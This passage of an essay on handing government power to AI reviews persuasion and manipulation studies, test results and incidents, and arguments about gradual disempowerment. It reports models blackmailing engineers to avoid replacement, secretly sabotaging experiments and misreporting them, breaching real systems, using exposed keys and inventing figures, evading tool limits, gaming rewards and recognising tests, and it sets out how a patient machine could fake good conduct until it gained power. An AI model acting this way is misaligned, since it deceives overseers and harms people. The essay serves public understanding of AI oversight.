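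However, AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders', even though opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner. Both effects had mostly faded when the team contacted listeners again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to tell apart from zero.

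AI was also better than canvassers at getting people to donate. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 over seven years. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. When the team offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

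In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that people may treat a fraction of a pound very differently from a real donation. The canvassers also had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. They might do better on a doorstep, and a politician or a trusted friend might do better still. But campaigns send an enormous number of text messages, so typed conversation is still an important setting.

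### Advertisements and election campaigns

Political campaigns mostly reach voters through advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four models with a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that American public colleges charge state residents. The video raised the share of people who supported this by 13.5 percentage points. The models raised it by 20.3 points on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 raised it by 22.4.

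Part of that lead may come from attention, because the chatbot wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, and people spend much less time on the subject when they watch a short video. The comparison still makes sense for a campaign manager if voters are willing to spend the time.

Chen and colleagues also found that instructing a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. When they reused the instruction from the *Science* experiments, it made little difference to three of the models and made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, cutting its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. This result doesn't contradict the experiment in which the AI had to slow down.

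Views on candidates seem harder to move than views on college fees, at least in the United States. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments with voters before elections in three countries. Chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10. Roughly one person in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in the other two countries, changed how they said they would vote. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, so telling voters this does not remove the effect.

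Most of the claims the team checked in those experiments were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. David Rand, a senior author, thinks the models were repeating patterns in their training text. If a machine misinforms some voters more than others, it could tilt an election even if nobody told it to.

### True answers and false ones

A better persuader is useful if it mainly convinces people of true claims. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this with a quiz of two-choice questions. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and the quiz taker did not know which. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

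| Persuader | Quiz takers who went along when it argued for the right answer | Quiz takers who went along when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 3 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and about 10 when it argued for a wrong one. The first gap may be small because most people were already choosing the right answer. Claude was more persuasive, but being persuaded by it was weaker evidence that an answer was right. Persuaders argued for the right answer about half the time, so people who went along with a human were right in 85.1 / (85.1 + 35.4), or 71 per cent, of cases, compared with 88.6 / (88.6 + 45.7), or 66 per cent, for those who went along with Claude.

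The influence of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, faded over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues think people became warier once they realised how unreliable it was. To keep people's support, a machine might have to be right more often than this one was, at least on matters that people could check.

The same ability can also do good. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 then answered that evidence point by point over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent. Linch notes that the drop was still there two months later, which is striking compared with earlier attempts. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true. The team later put a version online as DebunkBot.

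This looks like rational persuasion at its best, because people gave their own reasons and the model answered them. It also suggests that people are more open to facts than many psychologists had thought. But in 2026 Costello and other researchers reported that a model told to argue for conspiracy theories could raise belief in them about as much as a model told to argue against them could lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people.

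### Whether manipulation works better

A machine might also try guilt, fear or pressure. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. The subjects were public policy, investments and food supplements. They split people into three groups:

1. One group read cards that favoured one side.
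2. Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive.
3. The last talked to a model with the same hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.

In the policy experiments, the team checked the model's replies for eight such techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. The model used at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the hidden goal. The lower figure may be more worrying because nobody had asked the model to manipulate.

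On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the manipulative version was better than the other at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing them. On supplements, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version did. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries.

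So counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to measure a machine's influence. If a regulator banned those eight techniques, the machine might sway political opinion just as much, and it could still make more claims than anyone can check.

The experiments may also understate how effective manipulation can be, because researchers are not allowed to cause serious harm. Linch describes a study that lacked this restraint. Researchers in Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with real users of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts lied about themselves, posing for example as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. They were better at changing minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's users. The researchers dropped the study after a public outcry, so nobody can say how much of that success came from the lies. Linch still finds the study more realistic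 than most experiments, since people who misuse AI will not follow ethical rules either.

### Support without any argument

People may also support a machine because of their assumptions about machines. Wiener's suspicion about the "presumed objectivity" of devices now has some experimental support. In 2025, Louise Lu and Zakary Tormala of Stanford, with Adam Duhachek, reported that people were more open to a message that opposed their views when they believed an AI had written it. They saw the AI as more objective than a human author and less interested in persuading them.

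That could help people listen to the other side, which most democracies need. But the assumption was based on the message's label, which doesn't show who chose the model's aims. Researchers instructed every chatbot in the persuasion experiments to argue for one side. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that build models could also decide which positions their models argue for. A reputation for neutrality would help a company that wanted to do this quietly.

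Surveys suggest that many people would let a machine govern, but the results depend heavily on the question. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked people whether they would cut the number of national MPs and give those seats to an AI. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain, but 69 per cent of respondents in Britain were against. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans what AI should be used for. Most were happy for it to look for fraud in benefit claims, which was roughly the purpose of Robodebt, but about six in ten said it should play no part in deciding how to govern the country.

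In the IE question, more machines also meant fewer politicians, so some of the 51 per cent may simply have disliked their politicians. Neither survey asked people to choose a particular system with a known record. The surveys do show that the idea has potential supporters, whom a machine seeking power could draw on.

### Why there is so little sign of it outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for the effects of AI persuasion and found hardly any, which is surprising if AI can out-argue champions. Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least 187 million dollars on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, yet the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. OpenAI's first report on covert foreign propaganda made with its tools described five operations, none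 of which had found much of a real audience.

The election result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it involved advertisements made with AI rather than conversations, and parties lose elections for many reasons. OpenAI's first report is also old. Tadepalli's most useful figure comes from a campaign that used chatbots to text with voters, which is close to what the experiments tested. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied.

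Simon thinks the main limit on AI persuasion is getting people's attention, which he considers harder than changing their minds. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs 48 to 75 dollars, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about 100 dollars by traditional methods. The saving is modest given that a chatbot needs no wages.

A simple calculation shows how experiments and daily life can both be as they seem. The average shift across all voters is

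share who hold a conversation × shift in each conversation × share of the shift that remains.

If a conversation with an AI system moves people by 10 points and 2 per cent of voters have one, the average shift across all voters is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 points. If 40 per cent of the effect remains a month later, the shift falls to 0.08 points. An ordinary opinion poll of a thousand people can easily be wrong by 3 percentage points, so it couldn't reliably detect an effect this small.

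| Situation | Share who hold a conversation | Shift in each | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign's chatbot, on election day | 2% | 10 points | 0.2 points |
| The same chatbot, a month later | 2% | 4 points | 0.08 points |
| An assistant that half of voters consult | 50% | 4 points | 2 points |

Tadepalli is right that AI persuasion has not visibly changed elections, but goes too far in concluding that success in studies does not carry over to the real world. It may carry over to the few people who take part. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly understood, is between that of an average person and an average professional. That seems too low for typed argument, but it may be about right for the whole task of finding and keeping an audience.

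As the last line of the table shows, this conclusion would change if a widely used assistant leaned towards one side. Even a much smaller shift than a campaign hopes for could then affect far more people, because hundreds of millions talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A campaign also has to interrupt people, whereas an assistant already has their attention because they came to it with a question. Rival chatbots might cancel one another out, as rival campaigns partly do, but not if one company's assistant had most of the users or if the main companies all favoured the same policy.

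Repetition would also matter, but nobody yet knows whether it would make AI systems more or less persuasive. Frequent conversations could renew an effect before it faded, or people could grow wary, as the quiz takers did. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as one of the main questions for future research.

A machine would find an audience most easily if it already held some public power. Someone who needs housing benefit, for example, has to deal with whatever system handles the claim, and will probably read its explanations carefully. If the machine's future depended only on the few officials who could switch it off, it would need to reach only them.

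## Whether a machine's aims can be known before it is given power

A machine that argues well for its own rule may still have aims that the people it ruled would hate, so they need a way to learn its aims before giving it power. Developers now publish much evidence about how their models behave, and newer models mostly behave better than older ones. But nearly all of this evidence comes from situations where people could still stop the model, and some comes from tests that the model recognised as tests. This evidence can justify giving machines more work under supervision, but not yet the power to make final decisions.

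### How people come to trust a surgeon, a judge and an aircraft

To be trusted with power, someone must be good at the job and have aims that are acceptable and will stay acceptable when circumstances change. Outsiders also need a way to check that the aims meet this standard, since anyone can claim that theirs do.

Surgeons earn trust partly through their record. They operate under supervision for years before operating alone, and New York State has published death rates for individual heart surgeons since the early 1990s. Patients also assume, usually without thinking about it, that another human being doesn't want them to die. A reckless surgeon can lose her licence or go to prison. These reasons for trust can fail. The English family doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 patients, by a public inquiry's count, while many of his patients thought highly of him.

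Judges are deliberately hard to punish, because a judge who feared dismissal might rule to please the government. Courts rely more on inspection than on punishment. Judges hear most cases in public and give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the result. Judges also depend on other people to carry out their rulings.

Aircraft regulators want each kind of catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low to measure with test flights. Engineers instead work out how each part can fail and calculate how likely several failures are to happen together. They can do this because they know what every part is for, and because an aircraft has no motives that could make it behave differently during an inspection.

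| Ground for trust | Surgeon | Judge | Aircraft | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Years of operations | Years of rulings | Millions of flights | Long for everyday tasks, but a new version may behave differently |
| Shared nature | Strong | Strong | None | Partial, through training on human writing |
| Sanctions | Loss of licence, prison | Weak by design | Only for its makers | Certain only for its makers |
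| Inspection | Colleagues in the room | Open court, reasons, appeals | Engineers understand the parts | People can see its conduct but little of its workings |

A track record carries over best. A model can handle more cases in a day than a surgeon does in a career, and one copy's record is evidence about every identical copy. But even a perfect record proves less than people tend to think. Suppose a system has handled n independent cases without a disaster. The highest disaster rate p that remains reasonably compatible with that record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, comes from

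(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p is about 3/n.

A thousand cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3 per cent. That rate may be acceptable for parking fines, but it is far too high for decisions that could ruin a country, and nobody can test a machine by having it run a country a thousand times.

Machines share human nature only unevenly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has emotion-like patterns, but strengthening just one of them more than tripled the rate at which an early version of the model resorted to blackmail. GPT-5.4 often failed to rank outcomes consistently when researchers varied them by degrees. Sanctions are an even weaker safeguard. Developers can retrain or delete a model, but that deters it only if its aims give it a reason to avoid such treatment, and then it also has a reason to hide what it does. Crooked officials have the same reason to hide their actions,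 but we know roughly what officials want.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic first reported blackmail in May 2025, after pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4. The model read emails suggesting that a newer model would soon replace it. In 84 per cent of runs it threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. It did so even when told that the replacement would have similar values.

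*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues for Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies. Each model was given a harmless business goal and control of a fictional company's email. The model then read that the company planned to replace it, that the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal, or both, and it also found a secret it could use for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Other scenarios gave models the chance to leak documents to a competitor or let an executive die.

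Critics called all this contrived, with some reason. The emails left the model few good options, and because it was trained on thousands of thrillers, it may have continued the story as a thriller would. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic’s Claude AI model* stresses that the scenarios were fictional and designed to probe worst-case behaviour. A commentator for O'Reilly believed nobody had seen such behaviour outside research. Lynch and colleagues had themselves warned that the arrangement of clues might have prompted the blackmail.

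Anthropic's later explanation partly supports the critics. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on survival. This makes the blackmail easier to understand but no less dangerous. A similar situation could plausibly arise in government, where a machine at the centre of a state would read many emails and might learn both that it was going to be replaced and that a minister had a secret.

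*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case, this one outside the laboratory. After the volunteer in charge of a software library rejected an agent's proposed change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision.

Their own new tests were again simulations. In one, a model works as a research agent at an AI company whose superiors have decided to go ahead with an experiment despite the model's objections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those, it reported that the experiment had run successfully and admitted the tampering only when the project leader asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of them did interfere without permission, but they told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this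 in 13 of 20 runs.

In another scenario, the founder of a failing company has quietly paid himself $35,000. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him mislead investors and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it recognised the fraud and warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop. The same model behaved in both ways, and a government would have trouble with an official who did either.

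Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to some of the models, so their rates can't be used to rank the models. Twenty runs are also very few. A model that sabotaged 5 per cent of experiments would have a 36 per cent chance of sabotaging none of the twenty.

### What models did on real systems in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed more serious incidents, in which three Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. The company later found a fourth case from January.

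At first Anthropic blamed the set-up, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. In September it withdrew that account and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

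Investigators reran the model from points midway through the episode, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies shown each piece of evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. Robodebt's officials did something similar when they left unwelcome legal advice in draft.

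Another model did stop once it realised that its target was real. That was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

These models were working without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products. Their behavior resembles that of the machine in Wiener's bottle factory, which does harm by pursuing an assigned goal too far. The company found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence, so nothing here looked like a plot to seize power.

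The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were much less severe. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms on real websites, got around data restrictions, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of their tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

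One of the forms Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages was a tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide, written as if by a witness it had invented. Its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and did not intend to deceive. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it misled nobody, but otherwise detectives could have questioned someone because of it, even if the model meant no harm.

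OpenAI has had similar trouble. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* describes six cases the company disclosed in 2026, including an agent that put a file on the public internet without asking the user, to have a source to cite. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes another, in which an unreleased model looking for revenue figures tried access keys that people had left exposed in public code repositories. One key worked but did not lead to the figures, so the model invented them and attributed them to the website it was supposed to use. This happened on 15 May, and OpenAI discovered it ten days later.

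OpenAI warns that these individual cases do not show how often its models behave this way. When it disclosed them, it also said that decisions about the future of AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine.

### How much later models have improved

Training can teach a model bad conduct that its developers did not intend. Much of a model's later training consists of tasks with automatic rewards, which a model can sometimes earn by cheating. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*, Anthropic found faults of this kind in more than 10 per cent of its training tasks. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its enclosure, attack outside systems and rewrite its own rewards. It had done none of these things to a comparable degree before that training.

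Better training has reduced some misbehaviour. Tech Times' *Anthropic Says 'Evil AI' Narratives Influenced Claude's Blackmail Behavior in Early Tests* (2026) attributes the end of the blackmail to training that taught the principles behind good decisions alongside examples of good behaviour. Some OpenAI models had been leaving themselves notes with instructions to conceal mistakes. Mediafax reports that the rate of such notes in training fell by seven-eighths from one model to a later one.

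| Behaviour | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in Anthropic's test scenarios | Up to 96% | None since Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Severely harmful action in a replica of the faulty cybersecurity exercise | About 80% (Claude Mythos 5) | About 30% (Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) |
| Notes during training that tell the model to conceal faults | 2.15% of those monitored (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.27% (GPT-6 Astra) |

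The progress is real but uneven. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the company called both its best aligned and its greatest alignment risk. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder work and wider access. If a model misbehaves half as often but does ten times the damage each time, the expected harm is five times as great. Mythos 5, a later model, did unusually badly on tests of bias and recklessness. Citizens who had come to trust one version would have had to judge the next one afresh.

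### Why passing a test proves less than failing one

A test can show that a model is capable of behaving badly, but a pass does not prove that its aims are good, because the model may have recognised the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests this way. In 2015 the company admitted that software in the cars detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

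The table's zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, the first in Anthropic's run of models that did not blackmail, deserves less confidence than it seems to. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the model as substantially more aligned than its predecessor. But in a passage that Willison quotes, the company declined to publish full results from the blackmail scenarios and two related ones because the model often remarked that they were tests. Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to show what it would do in a real emergency.

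Models do not always behave better when they recognize a test. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. In Anthropic's replica of the cybersecurity exercise, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated might be safe, or it might, like Mythos 5, be too ready to believe that real things are simulated.

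Tests can also miss behavior that depends on what has happened to a model beforehand. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found that rejecting the answers of Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google, made it express more frustration and break rules more often. Most tests use a fresh copy that has had no such setbacks. A machine in government would have a long history of them, such as failed bills and wrong forecasts.

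Low stakes also limit what tests can show. A clerk who never steals from the petty cash may be honest, or may not think it worth losing his job for 20 pounds. Researchers can invent a test in which a model appears to control a power grid, but the more power the story gives the model, the less believable it becomes. Only a model that really controlled the grid would provide the evidence people want, and by then they would have handed over control. Anthropic regards building tests that represent real use as an open research problem. Its own checks before release had given no warning of misconduct as severe as the cybersecurity incidents.

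### Looking inside the model

It would help a great deal if researchers could read a model's aims from its internal activity, because they could then rely less on its behavior. Training produces a language model as an immense set of numbers. Nobody designed the model's parts, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they do. This field is called interpretability.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes mixed results in matching a model's neurons to concepts. Researchers first tried and failed to match each artificial neuron with one concept. In 2023 they had more success matching concepts with combinations of neurons, including one for "God" in a tiny model. By 2025 they were disappointed with the method's results on full-sized models. Different teams produced different maps of the concepts in the same model, and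 the supposed "God" pattern could respond to text with no logical connection to religion. Lie detectors based on such maps generally did no better than simpler ones.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to understand models completely and had chosen narrower problems on which it could measure success. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Anthropic researchers who altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to counteract its recognition of tests. This is a promising way to test a model that can recognize tests, provided that the change does not also alter the behavior the researchers want to observe.

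In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire reported that neurons in large language models are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. In preliminary checks of one open model, about 90 per cent of the neuron responses he examined had one main job. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* takes this seriously as a possible breakthrough, but considers the field very far from solving its problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but says it does not show that a solution is near. Even a full list of what each neuron responds to would not by itself reveal a model's aims, because researchers would still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to produce a decision.

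The Mythos 5 investigation is a fair example of what looking inside a model can currently add. Anthropic relied mainly on the model's actions and written reasoning, although models do not always write down everything they are thinking. It also examined internal activity as a further check. This evidence weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less sure the internet was simulated than its statements implied. That supported the findings from the reruns but could not have settled the matter alone.

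### What outsiders can check

Outsiders mostly depend on developers for this evidence, and developers can be slow to find it. Philadelphia's police learned of the false tip more than two months after the model sent it. The January break-in became known only in August because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

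Independent review has started. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an early risk report for Anthropic with access to unpublished evidence. It agreed with the company's conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence. It has also agreed to investigate the four break-ins and will have access to staff, who may share confidential information. In a later report, on Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show redacted passages to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

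Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft even if its maker objects, while a reviewer who works by agreement can only publish its doubts. A citizen deciding whether to let a machine run the courts would also be trusting the reviewer. People routinely trust aircraft inspectors in this way, but those inspectors have methods that they know work.

### Trust by steps, and the last step

Supporters of delegation can answer that no institution proved its good aims in advance. Parliaments, central banks and air traffic controllers gained trust by doing limited jobs well and then receiving larger ones. A benefits agency could similarly take a machine's advice for a year, compare it with what officials later found about each claim, then let the machine decide small claims subject to appeal. Each step would provide evidence about whether to take the next, and a failure would hurt relatively few people.

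Studying a machine's failures is a sound way to build trust, as long as people respond properly to what they find. In 2026, OpenAI took an internal model offline and added safeguards after the model repeatedly got round restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the company for this, but argues that learning from failures works only if developers find the underlying fault. If they only patch the symptoms, the fault remains while the model becomes more capable.

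The step to final power is different, and invented numbers help to explain why. Suppose a machine with bad aims values carrying on in its job at 10, a successful seizure of control at 100, and a failed one, after which people delete it, at 0. If an attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, it is worth 5, which is less than 10, so the machine does its job. At 15 per cent the attempt is worth 15, so the machine tries. An advantage of small steps is that this attempt will probably fail, and people will find out what the machine was like while they can still stop it.

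Suppose a machine with bad aims expects that a few more years of good conduct will bring it final power, and that an attempt to act on those aims would then have a 90 per cent chance of success. It does better to wait than to try earlier at worse odds, so it behaves perfectly until then. Its record would look the same as that of a machine with good aims, so promising to reward good conduct with final power makes good conduct weaker evidence of a machine's aims.

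Nobody has found a current model with such a patient plan, and perhaps nobody ever will. But a machine can also go wrong without any plan once it is given final power, because that is a new situation. The people who used to correct it would depend on its decisions, and much of the information it received would describe the effects of its own past actions. No trial can reproduce these conditions while someone outside can still end the trial.

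Human rulers present the same difficulty. In 49 BC Julius Caesar became dictator of Rome, held elections and gave up the office after eleven days. Five years later he accepted it for life. Romans who judged him by his first dictatorship had accurate evidence, but only of how he behaved when he held the office briefly during a civil war he had not yet won.

While people wait for better evidence, human governments will go on making mistakes that a machine might have avoided. That is a good reason to take the early steps promptly, but a much weaker reason to take the last one, because people already get most of the benefit of a machine's skill while they can still overturn its decisions.

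## How delegated power could become impossible to take back

A legal right to overturn a machine's decisions or take back its power protects people only while they can use that right in practice. They might lose that ability if they come to depend on the machine, if it persuades them to keep it, or if a few people use it to take power from everyone else. Critics have good answers to all three fears, and as of late 2026 people can probably still take back nearly everything they have delegated. But keeping that ability is worth some sacrifice, even when the machine is probably a good one.

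Cities already depend completely on electricity and pumped water, so dependence alone is not the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where their society is going and have no realistic way to regain it. They could still be numerous and well off.

### Gradual dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any machine seizing it. In outline, their argument goes like this:

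1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at more and more of this work, and competition punishes any company, agency or state that declines to use them.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people lose ways to apply pressure, such as strikes.
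4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI systems pursue it more effectively than human staff did.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that no longer needs workers can still spend its profits on lobbying, for example.
6. Eventually people have too little money and influence to reverse any of this.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that live off oil. A government that depends on income tax has to keep its taxpayers reasonably healthy and content, while one that sells oil can more easily ignore them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might also find its citizens easier to ignore. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions may survive if they are already strong when the money arrives.

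There is good evidence of competitive pressure. By late July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will likewise feel unable to slow down for human operators, who may also cost more than machines.

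Power could start shifting to AI without anyone losing their job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first lose out to other people who work with AI assistants. For example, a benefits office could keep every caseworker while its decisions came to reflect the AI assistant's priorities.

People's skills can fade while they rely on a machine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

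In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) is more concerned about people losing the ability to judge, challenge and refuse what a machine does for them. Each task they successfully delegate can remove a chance to practise that judgement, and the loss is hard to notice because the work itself may be improving. Yao adds that refusing a system is useful only if people can rebuild what it replaced. An agency that dismissed its caseworkers ten years ago may have the legal right to switch its system off, but nobody there will know how to decide a claim without it.

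The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a related process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure, so it will improve faster at persuading people than at helping them find out what is true. He doubted that everyone would agree at any one moment that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and countries that slowed down would fall behind. Military leaders might one day find that their orders had no effect.

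In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared large-scale delegation to taking on 100 billion employees, and suggested that after a while almost everyone who does any work in the world would oppose undoing it.

For people to lose control this way, AI systems must become able to replace nearly all the work that gives people bargaining power. Competition must also be stronger than the laws that restrain it, and people must fail to act together until it is too late. Finally, the AI systems must do little to protect human influence. A system that cared about keeping people in charge might warn them early, but one that simply served its company would have no reason to.

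### Whether people would push back in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat society as passive. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a global, permanent loss of control less likely.

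Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict. But although the machine-breakers resisted, they lost, so their example is not evidence that resistance works. He also expects "AI-loyalists", people and businesses whose income depends on AI, to defend it against its opponents. If that happened, withdrawing power from a machine would mean defeating a large part of the public.

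A machine that ran courts, hospitals and power stations would be hard to give up, even if people knew it was doing harm. Coal and oil have been hard to give up in the same way, although governments have known about the damage for decades. Governments found it far easier to give up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and phased out nearly all production of them under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. That was easier because manufacturers had substitutes and few people noticed the change.

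Even a successful reversal can be slow. Jedlička uses Britain's railway "gauge war" to illustrate how early choices become fixed. Parliament settled the dispute over track width in 1846, but the Great Western Railway did not convert the last of its broad track until 1892.

Critics can also point out that people would keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment partly by saying that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues, in effect, that this may not be enough, because people could keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moved elsewhere. The dispute is about whether elected governments would still have enough knowledge and staff of their own to carry out what voters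 decided.

American politics in 2026 gives some support to each side. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. He thinks AI was about the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash in the November elections. Voters cared about the problem, but Congress was slower to act. In September, The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* described a bipartisan bill that would require developers to remain able to suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. No AI bill was close to passing, and a new Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a presidential veto.

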